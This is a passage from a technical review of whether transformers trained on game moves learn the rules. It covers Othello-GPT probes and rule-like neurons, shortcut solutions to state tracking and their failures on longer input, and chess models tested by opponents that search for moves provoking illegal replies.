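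Yuan and Søgaard also asked the models for two moves in a row, and the error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 detour tests, in which the random-play Othello-GPT completed at least 96% of its games legally. Even a 1.5% error rate per move would leave only about 42% of games fully legal after 58 moves. Yuan and Søgaard's method of generating pairs of moves may account for part of the increase.

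One study's main evidence that different Othello models share a board representation is a linear map fitted from one model's activations to another's. After alignment, the average cosine similarity was between 69% and 97%, depending on the pair of models and the games. But the models had trained on only 20,000 games, and in random games 27% to 38% of their top predictions were illegal. Models at that stage can resemble one another without representing the board accurately. The alignment shows that different architectures learn similar features, but probes and edits give better evidence of whether they represent the board.

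In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) changed the game instead of the architecture. They trained networks of Othello-GPT's size on 20 million sequences from each of two games, with the sequences unlabeled by game. One variant, NoMidFlip, has the same legal-move rule as Othello, but a move flips only the two outermost discs in an enclosed line. In another, DelFlank, enclosed discs leave the board, and a player may place a disc next to any disc of their own.

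A network trained on Othello and NoMidFlip represented both boards in almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between the two games' probe directions in most layers. For Othello and DelFlank, the similarity was only about 0.67, but using one game's directions to edit boards in the other worked nearly as well as using that game's own. The representation of a disc's owner therefore does not depend on a particular flipping rule.

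A third variant, Iago, is ordinary Othello with the names of the squares shuffled. Probe directions for corresponding squares had a similarity of 0.03, which is what chance would produce. Chawla and colleagues then found the rotation that best matched one set of directions to the other, which raised the similarity to 0.98. A rotation in 512 dimensions can bring even unrelated directions closer together, but shuffled probes reached only 0.68. The researchers also fitted one rotation to the activations of all layers together. When they gave the network an ordinary game and rotated its activations at any layer except the last, it predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly.

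The rotation shows that the network's representation of the board doesn't depend on what the squares are called, but it can't show that a general rule computes that representation. Iago has the same rules as Othello, so a large collection of special cases that works for one game would work equally well for the other after renaming the squares.

NoMidFlip poses a different problem, because one sequence can be legal in both games and lead to two different boards. The best possible prediction after a sequence $s$ then combines both games. If $V(s,g)$ is the set of legal moves in game $g$, it gives a move $a$ the probability

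$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_g P(g \mid s)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[a \in V(s,g)]}{|V(s,g)|}.$$

Chawla and colleagues traced how the network chooses between the games. The MLP in the fourth layer responds to squares where the two boards differ, and an attention head in the fifth layer passes this information on. Among moves legal in only one of the games, Othello's share of the probability was 0.48 without intervention. It rose to 0.68 when they changed the circuit's activity to favour Othello and fell to 0.01 when they changed it to favour the other game.

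With DelFlank, the network handled shared sequences differently. Some sequences are legal in both games for 50 or more moves, but DelFlank allows so many moves that its random games almost never follow them. Of the 20 million DelFlank training games, about 19 should still be legal Othello games at move 10, and at most one after move 12. On longer shared sequences, probes read the Othello board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. Boosting the signal for DelFlank in the second layer raised accuracy on the DelFlank board to 77.4%.

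A long sequence that is legal in both Othello and DelFlank almost certainly came from Othello, so a network trained on both games is right to predict Othello moves. A test that counted only DelFlank boards would record this as a failure on legal input. An experimenter who trains a network on several processes therefore has to check whether it has correctly inferred a different generating process before concluding that it learned the rules poorly.

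### A rule about four squares in a line

Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't update the board once per move, as a short program would. It can attend to earlier moves, but each layer can use only what the layers below it computed there. If a board is complete only after the sixth layer, the first six layers can't use it to compute the next board.

The network nevertheless updates the board accurately. Cao and colleagues took 1,000 positions between moves 10 and 34 in which one legal move flipped a single disc and another legal move by the same player left it alone. They compared a probe's odds of "mine" over "yours" for that disc after each move, and found that the odds differed by a factor of about a million. Nanda and colleagues also found that a linear probe could identify the discs a move had just flipped. Subtracting that signal for one disc changed the network's predictions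 as if the disc had not been flipped (0.486 errors, compared with 1.686 without the edit), although less reliably than other edits did.

One neuron in the second layer, which Singh and colleagues describe from earlier work, gives an idea of how the network may compute these updates. It follows a rule about four squares in a line:

- If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

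Here "theirs" means the player who has just moved, because the network already represents the board from the other player's side. Suppose that before this player took A4, they held D4 and their opponent held B4 and C4. The move encloses B4 and C4 and flips them, so B4, C4 and D4 are now all "theirs", and the rule is right.

But A4 may have been legal because of a line in another direction. If B4 and C4 belong to the player about to move and D4 is empty, no discs in this row flip. The neuron still fires, because it detects only whether B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes all three squares toward the wrong state. The model then represents the board correctly only if other neurons outweigh this one.

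According to the "bag of heuristics" account, Othello-GPT computes the board largely from many rules of this kind. Each rule covers a small part of the board and is right more often than not, and their contributions add up in the residual stream. The rule for A4 applies only there, so the same pattern on another row would need its own neurons, whereas a program would use the same few lines of code everywhere.

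### An automated search for rule-based neurons

Singh and colleagues looked for such rules by training a decision tree for each MLP neuron to predict its activity from the contents of the squares, the last move and the discs that move turned over. A decision tree makes each prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests, here at most four, so it can be written out as rules. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The other 1,135 may follow longer rules or take part in computations spread over many neurons.

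To test whether the rules describe what the neurons do, Singh and colleagues replaced the well-described neurons with their trees. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they switched these neurons off instead, its performance fell sharply, especially for neurons in the sixth and seventh layers.

They then tested individual rules. For each playable square, they chose two patterns of three squares that would each make a move there legal, such as a diagonal line and a row. They switched off the neurons whose rules matched the first pattern, and measured the effect in positions that contained only the first pattern and in positions that contained only the second. The results were clearer for the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four area:

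| Effect on the move | First pattern present | Second pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Probability below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |
| Legal moves still ranked above all others | 99.8% of cases | 99.9% of cases |

The neurons matter much more for the patterns their rules describe than for others, which is good evidence that the rules are real. But the effect is far from complete. In about two thirds of cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, and an illegal move almost never overtook a legal one. Singh and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of predicting these moves. Across all 60 squares, the contrast was weaker, with the probability falling below 1% of its original value in 5.8% of cases for the first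 pattern and 1.5% for the second.

Their search could only find rules about individual neurons. They mention other work that found circuits for carrying changes of ownership from move to move, and no short rule describes those circuits. The trees therefore support the view that local rules account for much of the network's computation, particularly in turning the board into legal moves, but not that they account for all of it.

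### Three ways to break the rules

If the network relies on rules that sometimes fail, its illegal moves might show where those rules fail. Cao and colleagues sorted illegal moves into three kinds: moves to an occupied square, moves to an empty square that enclose nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the opponent.

The model played 1,000 games against itself, sampling each move from its predicted probabilities. Every move was legal in 885 games. The other 115 games contained illegal moves, which implies an error rate of about one in 500 moves, or 0.2%. The 2022 error rate was lower, at 0.01%, because that test considered only the most probable move, whereas sampling sometimes picks an improbable one.

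Cao and colleagues also plot a probability of illegal moves that rises to 7.1% by move 58. This is easy to misread as a 7.1% risk at that move. If $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to illegal moves at step $t$, the curve shows

$$1 - \prod_{t' \le t} (1 - p_{t'}),$$

which is the accumulated risk since the start of the game. They averaged it over games that were still legal and left out positions in which a player had to pass, which helps explain why it stays below 11.5%. The curve is no evidence of a collapse late in the game.

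They also tried to detect illegal moves from the activations, mostly using real games in which they had replaced a move with an illegal one. A linear probe told legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. When it also had to identify which rule the move broke, accuracy was 78%, and moves to occupied squares were the hardest to identify. This is surprising, since occupied squares are the easiest part of the board to read. It may be because the probe uses the activations after the move, when the square is occupied whether or not the move was legal.

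A second detector needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations travel between consecutive moves,

$$d_t = \lVert h_t - h_{t-1} \rVert,$$

compares this distance with its usual value at that point in a game, and looks for a change between the four steps before a move and the four after it. Given one legal and one illegal move, it ranked the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Using the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of the raw activations raised this to about 75%. At the best threshold for the raw activations, the detector still flagged 37% of legal moves in the test games. It is too weak to be useful as an alarm, but it does show that illegal moves leave a trace even though the training data contained none.

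### Whether local rules leave gaps

A collection of local rules can predict the legal moves in Othello exactly. Each rule checks for a pattern such as "H3 is empty, G4 is theirs and F5 is mine", and a move is legal if and only if at least one of its patterns is on the board. There are 960 such patterns for the 60 playable squares, counting every direction and every possible number of enclosed discs. Othello-GPT has 16,384 MLP neurons, enough for a separate detector for each pattern. A model with all 960 detectors would make the same predictions as one that used a general rule.

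A network can learn a general rule from all games, but it needs separate examples for each pattern in a list. Patterns with five or six enclosed discs are rarer than patterns with one, so a network that uses a list should make more of its mistakes on the rarer patterns. Cao and colleagues sorted illegal moves by the rule they broke, not by how rare the pattern was, so their results don't settle whether the network uses a rule or a list.

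Working out the board from the moves is harder to reduce to a complete list of rules, because the owner of a disc can depend on a long chain of earlier flips. Rules like the one for A4 omit information they would need to always be right, so they rely on other rules to correct their mistakes. Training rewards these corrections only for the combinations of moves in the training data. If the heuristics account is right, gaps are most likely in this step, and the successful edits to unreachable boards are not evidence against such gaps.

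The high scores on the continuation and detour tests are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the detours were mostly ordinary input for the random-play model. Replacing one of its moves with a random legal one still produced a game of random moves, like those it trained on. Using the move the model ranked last was only slightly more unusual, because all legal moves should be about equally likely in such games.

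A better test would use legal games with features that random play rarely produces. Of the cases researchers have measured, passes come closest to this. According to *How High Is 0.6?*, Othello-GPT predicted a legal move in 99.94% of positions overall but in only 98.67% after a pass, an error rate more than 20 times as high. Nanda and colleagues had found attention heads that attend only to every other move, which separates the two players' moves as long as they alternate. A pass breaks this alternation. The network must have some way of detecting passes, or it would fail much more often after them.

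## Shortcut solutions to state tracking and their failure on longer or shifted input

Like Othello-GPT, most transformers have too few layers to follow a long sequence at one layer per token. Liu and colleagues proved in 2022 that for any finite automaton, some transformer can compute the exact state after every token in any sequence up to a chosen length, using far fewer layers than there are tokens. They call these solutions shortcuts. Errors arise when a model learns only part of a shortcut during training.

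### Combining moves instead of following them

The general theorem treats each token as a function that sends every state to a next state. Take the version of the five-position line on which every move is legal and a walker at the wall stays put. Two consecutive moves combine into a single function, and two such functions combine into a function for four moves:

| Moves | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 | From 5 |
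|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| right | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| left, right | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| right, left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| left, right, right, left | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

A network can work out the combined effect of two moves without knowing where the walker is. It can therefore combine neighbouring tokens first, then neighbouring pairs, and so on, doubling the number of moves covered each time. Seven doublings cover 128 tokens, and the number of layers needed for a sequence of length $T$ grows only in proportion to $\log T$.

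The shallower construction needs a wider network, with a residual stream whose size is proportional to the number of states and MLPs whose size is proportional to the square of that number. For a map of 4,580 intersections, the square is about 21 million, and for Othello's $10^{28}$ positions the network would be far too large to build. The theorem shows that limited depth alone doesn't prevent exact tracking, but it doesn't explain how the taxi and Othello networks work.

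For a large class of automata, called solvable, the transformer's depth need not grow with the length of the input. The proof uses the Krohn-Rhodes theorem of 1965, which breaks such an automaton into counters that wrap around and memory cells that a token can overwrite. A single layer can handle either kind of part, and the number of layers depends only on the number of states. The exceptions include the automaton that tracks every possible reordering of five objects. If a transformer of fixed depth and manageable width could simulate it, two classes of circuits would be equal, which Liu and colleagues conjecture is false.

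### Parity and the line with walls

In the parity task, the tokens are 0 and 1, and the state is whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. A step-by-step solution keeps one bit and flips it at each 1. The shortcut needs only one layer. Attention gives equal weight to all $t$ tokens so far, which yields their average, and multiplying by $t$ gives the number of ones:

$$c_t = t \cdot \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} x_i .$$

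The MLP then has to output 0 if $c_t$ is even and 1 if it is odd. A standard MLP computes a piecewise linear function, so it needs a bend at every whole number, and its output continues in a straight line after the last bend. An MLP with just enough bends for counts up to 40 is therefore wrong at 41. Training also doesn't constrain the output for counts that never occur in the data.

Counting alone fails on the line with walls, but Liu and colleagues construct a two-layer solution for a line of any length, provided that the network can also take maxima. The network computes running totals, adding 1 for "right" and subtracting 1 for "left", and then finds the walker's most recent visit to a wall. Ordinary counting works from that visit onwards.

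The running totals are enough to find the visit to the wall. Suppose a walker starts at position 1 and receives the moves right, right, right, left, right, right, right, left, left. The running totals are 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, so simply adding the final total to the starting position puts the walker at position 4. Going back from the end, we have to reach the first total, 1, before the highest and lowest totals differ by 4, the distance between the walls. The highest total in that stretch is 5. A net gain of four steps always ends at the right-hand wall, so the walker was at position 5 when the total was 5. The two leftward moves after that take it to position 3, which is correct.

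In trained networks, Liu and colleagues found attention heads that match this construction. Some heads spread their attention evenly, as a running total requires, and others detected visits to the walls. They consider this a preliminary look at the mechanism because they examined only attention patterns.

### What training finds

The theorems establish that suitable weights exist, which doesn't guarantee that training finds them. Liu and colleagues tested this on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 tokens with the correct state after every token as the target. They trained 20 networks at each depth from 1 to 16 layers. For every automaton, the best network named more than 99% of the states correctly on new sequences of the same kind, but a typical network could do much worse:

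| Task | Layers | Best of 20 networks | Median network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of nine positions with walls | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Parity | 4 | 100% | 80.9% |
| Reorderings of five objects | 8 | 51.8% | 37.6% |
| Reorderings of five objects | 16 | 99.9% | 99.1% |

One layer is enough for parity in theory, yet the median one-layer network scored 56.4%, barely better than guessing.

Next-token prediction reveals the state only indirectly, so it gives a network less help than these experiments did. When the targets contained only part of the state, such as whether the walker was at a wall, the best networks still scored at least 99.6%. Leaving out most of the targets was more harmful and lowered transformers' accuracy on reorderings of five objects. A recurrent network, which updates a memory once per token, still learned that task as well as before.

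### Unfamiliar counts and longer sequences

To test shifted input, Liu and colleagues trained networks to compute parity on 40-token sequences in which each token was equally likely to be 0 or 1. They then evaluated the networks on sequences with 5% to 95% ones. The transformers' accuracy fell as the proportion of ones moved away from one half, although the rule and the length stayed the same.

The counting shortcut explains why. Flipping a bit at each 1 works for any number of ones, but a network that counts has to learn the right output for each count. At a proportion of 90%, a sequence contains 36 ones on average. In training, only about one in 11 million sequences would have 36 or more ones, and no network trained on more than 5 million sequences.

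Unusually low counts caused more errors than high ones. In training, low counts mostly occurred near the start of a sequence, but in the test they often occurred near the end. When Liu and colleagues randomly shifted the position numbers during training, accuracy at low counts improved substantially. The network had apparently learned which counts go with which positions, a pattern that came from how the training sequences were sampled and isn't part of the rule.

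Length generalisation is the ability to apply a rule to sequences longer than those in training. Transformers trained on sequences of 40 tokens lost accuracy sharply when tested on longer ones, up to 128 tokens, both on parity and on matching nested brackets. Longer input in the parity task brings both untrained position numbers and counts above 40. Randomly shifting the position numbers by up to 400 places made them familiar. This improved accuracy considerably but did not make it perfect, so unfamiliar positions were only part of the problem. Chess models can also fail beyond their training length.

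An LSTM, which is a recurrent network, stayed perfect on all these parity and bracket tests. Transformers did too once Liu and colleagues trained them to write down the state after every token and biased their attention towards recent tokens. Each prediction then needs only the last written state and the next token, however long the sequence is. Without this bias, the network could still attend to everything, and writing the states did not help on longer sequences. The fix gives up the advantage of a shortcut, since 100 tokens now take 100 consecutive steps. Other researchers instead add a training objective that rewards a compact state.

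### Remembering one bit

Such errors also occur in tasks that don't involve counting. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, designed a task in which the network only has to remember one bit. Sequences alternate between instructions and bits. "Write" stores the next bit, "ignore" means the next bit doesn't matter, and the bit after "read" must match the last one stored. For example, "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read 0" is legal, but "write 0, ignore 1, write 1, read 0" is not. In principle, a single attention head can solve the task by attending to the latest "write".

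The training sequences had 256 instructions, of which about 80% were "ignore" and the rest were evenly split. Almost all the transformers correctly answered all 26,508 reads in new sequences of this kind. But the main model, with six layers and 19 million parameters, made occasional errors on both sparse sequences, with 98% "ignore", and dense ones, with 10%. The error rate varied widely between training runs that differed only in random seed. An LSTM with 133,000 parameters and a twentieth of the training steps made no errors in any of 100 runs.

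In sparse sequences, the model must often look further back to find the last "write". The chance that 100 consecutive instructions contain no "write" is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%, in training and $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, in the sparse test. Softmax attention to the right position also weakens as the number of positions grows. If that position has a score 5 points higher than every other, it receives 94% of the attention among 10 positions but only 23% among 500.

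Failures on dense sequences need a different explanation, because the latest "write" is usually only one or two instructions back. These sequences contain about 115 "writes" instead of 26, and the network has to pick the most recent. Liu and colleagues prove for a simplified network that even attention to a single position can select the wrong "write" unless the weights satisfy an exact condition.

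The experiments included 10,625 transformers. Penalties that sharpened the attention cut errors by about a factor of ten, but no change to the architecture or training method reliably eliminated them. Adding sparse and dense sequences to the training data worked far better, and 6 of 25 networks trained this way made no detectable errors. Most of the errors therefore come from what the training data left out. The architecture matters too, since the LSTM learned the exact rule without the added sequences.

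Recurrence does not always prevent these failures, though. In *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks to continue sums of two repeating patterns. For example, adding 1, 2, 3 to 1, 2 gives 2, 4, 4, 3, 3, 5, which then repeats. Transformers learned the training combinations of periods but failed on held-out combinations and on longer periods. Mamba and RWKV, two newer architectures that carry a state forward from token to token, failed too. This test is harder than the flip-flop task because each new combination is a new pattern that the network has to work out from the sequence.

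### A path whose first step goes unlearned

A network can also learn a wrong rule and fail on ordinary input. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) demonstrated this with graphs in which several arms lead away from a start node. The input lists all the links in random order, followed by the start and the goal, which lies at the end of one arm. The network has to write the path from start to goal.

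During training, the network predicts each node from the correct path up to that point. Every node after the start has only one onward link, so the network can find the current node in the list of links and copy the node it leads to, without using the goal. This simple rule fails only at the first step, where the network has to choose an arm. It could make that choice by tracing the links back from the goal.

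Once the network has learned to copy, training rewards tracing back only at the first step. That reward is all or nothing, because one wrong look-up in the chain usually leads to the wrong node. If each of $l$ look-ups could take one of $k$ forms, the network would have to search among $k^l$ combinations with no sign that it was getting closer.

The trained networks fitted all 200,000 training graphs. On new graphs with $d$ arms, they picked the correct arm about $1/d$ of the time, the rate expected by chance. To check for the copying rule, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the networks a randomly chosen first step. The networks nearly always followed the arm containing that step to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

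There was no distribution shift here, since the training and test graphs had the same shape and came from the same sampler. Next-token scores would understate the failure. With five arms of four nodes each, a network that picks the first node at random and copies the other three gets 80% of nodes right when given correct prefixes, but only 20% of full paths. The legal-move test would not detect the problem, because every arm begins with a real link.

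The networks did much better when they had to write the path backwards from the goal, even without pretraining, so they were able to learn the necessary look-ups. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried hiding the correct path during training, which makes copying impossible. On some of the easier graphs, the networks then learned to choose the correct arm, but in most cases they couldn't fit the training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that this remedy was inconsistent, but counts its successes as evidence that the correct prefixes cause the failure. Mamba failed in the same way as the transformers, which makes attention an unlikely cause.

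### Two learned ways to track reorderings

Later work looked more closely at which shortcuts transformers learn. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to report the order of three or five objects after each of 100 reorderings. They then changed the first reordering in a sequence, which changes the final answer, and copied activations from the original run into the opening part of the changed sequence, one layer at a time. If this restored the original answer, that part still held information the network needed at that layer.

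In some models, the part that Li, Guo and Andreas had to restore grew exponentially with depth, as expected if each layer combines neighbouring stretches of moves, as in the general theorem. Other models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then found the rest of the answer by combining stretches. Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence of step-by-step simulation in any model. They caution that the two methods must produce these patterns, but that the patterns don't prove a network uses either method.

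Both kinds of model were nearly perfect up to about the training length, but their accuracy dropped steeply beyond it. Models without the odd-even step were generally more accurate on longer sequences. Models that used the step still gave the correct odd-even answer at lengths where they got the full order wrong.

Small differences in training, sometimes only the order of the data, could decide which method a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models pretrained on text mostly learned to combine stretches directly, while those without pretraining mostly used the odd-even step.

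### Removing the written steps

Writing down every state made transformers robust, so a network might learn the correct procedure that way and then carry it out internally. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues tested this in *Learning through Internalization* (November 2026), using counters that wrap around after $n$ values and reorderings of three objects. They trained transformers to write every intermediate state for sequences of 15 to 25 tokens, then removed the written states from the training sequences one by one until the network had to give the final state immediately. They counted a run as a success if more than 95% of its final answers were correct.

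Networks trained from the beginning to give only the final state failed. The networks in the 2022 results had a target after every token, so the two findings don't conflict. Networks that wrote every state succeeded on both ordinary input and input with unusually high or low totals. After the written states were gradually removed, many networks still answered ordinary input perfectly, some of them with only one layer, but far fewer succeeded on unusual totals. In two runs that Tsilivis and colleagues show in detail, accuracy on unusual totals declined as more states were removed. These networks had started with a procedure that worked on both kinds of input, and it became less general during further training.

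The networks do not seem to have moved the written steps into successive layers. Among networks with roughly the same number of parameters, wider ones succeeded more often than deeper ones, and those with 25 layers did poorly on sequences of 25 tokens, even though they had one layer for every step. Counters with a prime number of values were also harder to internalise. Tsilivis and colleagues conjecture that this is because a network can split other counters into smaller ones. For example, a number's remainders after division by 2 and by 5 determine its last digit, so a counter with 10 values can be split into two smaller counters, but one with 11 values cannot.

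Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that training a simplified one-layer transformer with written steps and then removing them leads it to compute parity exactly on every possible input, even when it has to discover which tokens count toward the parity. The proof gives the network an MLP that already outputs 0 for every even number and 1 for every odd one, so it can handle any count. In the experiments, the MLP had to learn this function from examples, and they think this is the main reason those networks failed on unusual counts.

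## Chess models tested by opponents that seek an illegal move

Testing a model on unusual counts or longer sequences finds only the kinds of error the experimenter thought to look for. In their 2026 study, Balogh and Jelasity instead had chess models play Black against programs that make only legal moves but choose them to provoke an illegal reply. These opponents found errors in all 24 models, including some that play legally more than 99.9% of the time in ordinary games.

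### One counterexample is enough

Let $W(s)$ be the set of legal next moves after the sequence $s$, and let $\hat a(s)$ be the move that the model plays. The model is sound if

$$\hat a(s) \in W(s) \quad \text{for every legal } s \text{ with } W(s) \neq \varnothing.$$

The last condition leaves out finished games. A model is not sound if it plays an illegal move after even one legal sequence of moves. The compression and distinction tests need a threshold to decide which tokens a model allows, but this test doesn't because it checks only the move the model plays.

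The result depends on how the model chooses its moves. In the main experiments, it always takes the most probable token. If models instead sampled from the full distribution, none with a softmax output could be sound, because softmax gives every illegal token a nonzero probability.

A model can be sound without recovering the rules. On the five-position line, a model that always predicts "stay" is sound, although it does not track the current position. No chess move is legal in every position, so a chess model cannot be sound by always predicting the same move, but it could be sound and still never predict most of the legal moves.

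### What examples can and cannot guarantee

Gold (1967) studied a learner that sees only legal sequences, one at a time, and guesses the whole language after each one. He proved that no learner can settle on the right answer for every language that a finite automaton recognises. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, explain why with sets of integers. Suppose the answer is either all the integers or all the integers from some starting point up. An adversary lists 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "everything from 0 up", which it must eventually do because that could be the answer. The adversary then adds −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "everything from −1 up", and so on. The full list contains every integer, but the learner keeps changing its guess and never settles on that answer.

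Producing new members of an unknown set can be much easier than identifying the set. If the set is an arithmetic progression that continues upwards forever, a learner that has seen 3 and 7 can safely name 11, because the unknown step must divide 4. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for any countable list of infinite languages, an algorithm can eventually produce only new, legal sequences. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that a learner using the first language on the list that fits the examples could get stuck on one that contains the true language and more, since no legal example would ever contradict it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm keeps moving to smaller candidate languages, so it may end up producing only a narrow part of the true language.

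Soundness most resembles a version of this problem in which the adversary also supplies the beginning of a sequence for the algorithm to complete. An algorithm can eventually do this too, for a class of languages that includes every language recognized by a finite automaton, but no fixed number of examples is enough. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with two candidate languages that both contain every string beginning with *a*. Of the strings beginning with *b*, one language contains those of odd length and the other those of even length. A learner given a million strings beginning with *a* still can't determine how to complete *b*. A chess model trained on sensible games is in a similar position when a game opens with senseless moves.

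These theorems are a reason to test for soundness instead of full recovery, but they don't predict how well a chess model will do. They concern algorithms that can check whether a sequence belongs to any candidate language, which is very different from training a transformer. Chess also has only finitely many games if repeated positions end in a draw, so a learner could in principle wait until it had seen them all.

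### The models and their opponents

The 24 models use the GPT-2 design, with 12 layers and 86 million parameters. Balogh and Jelasity trained them on six sets of games. Three sets contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million games of random legal moves. The other three contain 500,000 high-quality games, about 8 million games in which the chess engine Stockfish plays White against engines of varying strength, and about 16 million human games from the website Lichess. No game is longer than 150 moves, counting each player's moves separately.

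For each set, they used four training recipes. The first is ordinary next-token prediction. In the second, which I will call distribution training, the target gives equal probability to every square with a movable piece, and then to every legal destination of the chosen piece, so it also identifies the illegal moves. The other two recipes each add a linear board probe to one of these and train it together with the network.

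Five kinds of opponent play White, and all of them make only legal moves:

- The illegal-move opponent looks for the move most likely to draw an illegal reply.
- The board-error opponent picks the move after which a probe reads the board worst.
- The detour opponent picks the move that the model ranks last, as in the adversarial detours on street maps.
- The random opponent picks any legal move.
- The self-play opponent picks the legal move that the model ranks first.

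If $sa$ is the game $s$ followed by White's move $a$, the illegal-move opponent plays

$$a^* = \underset{a \in W(s)}{\arg\max}\; \max_{b \notin W(sa)} m(b \mid sa).$$

Suppose the opponent plays White and has moved a pawn to e4 and a knight to f3, while the model, playing Black, has moved pawns to e5 and d6. The opponent tries every legal White move and computes the model's probabilities for Black's replies. To use invented numbers, if White moves a pawn to d4, the model might give its most likely illegal reply a probability of 0.002. If White instead moves the bishop to b5, giving check, the model might give 0.12 to moving the knight from g8 to f6, which is illegal because it leaves the king in check. The opponent plays the bishop move if no other move gives an illegal reply a higher probability. The model's most likely reply might still be the pawn move to c6, which legally blocks the check.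 In that case, the opponent repeats the search on its next turn. The attack succeeds when the model plays an illegal move.

This opponent can miss an error that it could have caused, so a failed attack does not prove that the model is sound. For example, it chooses a position where an illegal reply has probability 0.40 and a legal one 0.50 over a position where an illegal reply has probability 0.30 and a legal one 0.25, although the illegal reply is the more likely of the two only in the second position.

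### Legal in ordinary games, illegal under attack

Each attack began after ten moves from one of the model's training games, and Balogh and Jelasity used 1,000 such openings per model. Against the next-token models trained on random games, the illegal-move opponent succeeded in 99.6%, 99.9% and 97.2% of games, in order of increasing training data. A variant that adds up the probabilities of the illegal replies, instead of taking the highest, gave similar results. These are the figures for all six next-token models:

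| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games | Success of random opponent | Success of summed illegal-move opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 95.4% | 100% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 67.3% | 99.4% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.40% | 82.3% | 100% |
| 8 million Stockfish | 99.77% | 14.9% | 64.4% |
| 16 million human | 99.85% | 10.7% | 48.1% |

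Across all four recipes, the models trained on the three largest sets played legally in 99.75% to 99.98% of ordinary positions. More data made every kind of model harder to attack. For models trained on random games, though, it helped mainly against weak opponents, and the strongest opponent still won nearly always. The detour opponent did about as well as the random one, so a test that relied on detours would have greatly underestimated how easily these models fail.

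The opponent wins if the model makes an illegal move or predicts the end of the game too early. Against the illegal-move opponent, the next-token model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 44.5% of games and predicted a false ending in 50.2%. These false endings are real errors, because the model's training games ended only when the rules required it. But 70% of the human games stopped early, mostly because a player resigned or both agreed to a draw. The self-play opponent beat the model trained on the human games in 28.7% of games. An illegal move occurred in 3.0% of games and a false ending in 21.2%. Many of those endings may be reasonable predictions of when a human would resign.

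### Games beyond 150 moves

Many models, especially those with distribution training on large datasets, played reliably until about move 150 and then suddenly failed, which makes some comparisons misleading. The random opponent beat the distribution-trained model of human games 91.4% of the time and the next-token model 10.7% of the time. Yet games against the distribution-trained model lasted an average of 132 moves after the opening, compared with only 50 for the next-token model.

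A likely reason is that the next-token model learned to play well and soon checkmates an opponent who moves at random, while the distribution-trained model learned to treat all legal moves alike, so its games run past the limit. If so, the next-token model's apparent robustness would partly reflect its skill at chess. Only 15.1% of the distribution-trained model's games ended with an illegal move and 1.6% with a false ending. The published breakdown doesn't explain the other three quarters, which may involve outputs that aren't moves.

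Balogh and Jelasity see the collapse as a sign that the models lack an abstract board representation that works regardless of game length. A simpler explanation is that GPT-2's encodings for later positions in the sequence were never trained. They also trained 24 models with the LLaMA architecture, which encodes relative positions by rotation. Some continued to play legally after move 150, particularly those with distribution training. But the LLaMA models made more errors before move 150, so the encodings can't fully explain the models' illegal moves.

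### Random openings

The model of human games seemed unusually robust, but it had always started from openings in its training data. Balogh and Jelasity therefore opened with random legal moves, which lead to boards that human players rarely reach:

| Opponent | Training opening | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal-move | about 39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
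| Random | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| Self-play | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |
| Detour | about 7% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 37.4% |
| Board-error | about 6% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 24.5% |

The model's low failure rate after normal openings therefore depended on staying near the games it was trained on. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a model of skilled play concentrates its probability on a few sensible moves, which keeps the game similar to those in training. Some of the increase could instead occur because a player who starts in a chaotic position may take longer to win, which gives the opponent more chances to find an error.

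Random openings also make a model trained on human games predict worse play. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers on 16 million Lichess games. After 20 random opening moves, the larger model's score against the weakest level of Stockfish fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. A probe that estimates the players' skill from the activations classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. When Karvonen shifted the activations towards high skill, the score rose to 43.2%. The network therefore still had much of the lost strength, and was apparently imitating weak players because the openings resembled their play. Such imitation can't fully explain the illegal moves, though, because the weak players in the training data also moved legally.

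### A board that seems to have no effect

Balogh and Jelasity argue that in most of their models, the board state that a probe decodes has no causal effect on the next move. All their evidence comes from probes on the last layer.

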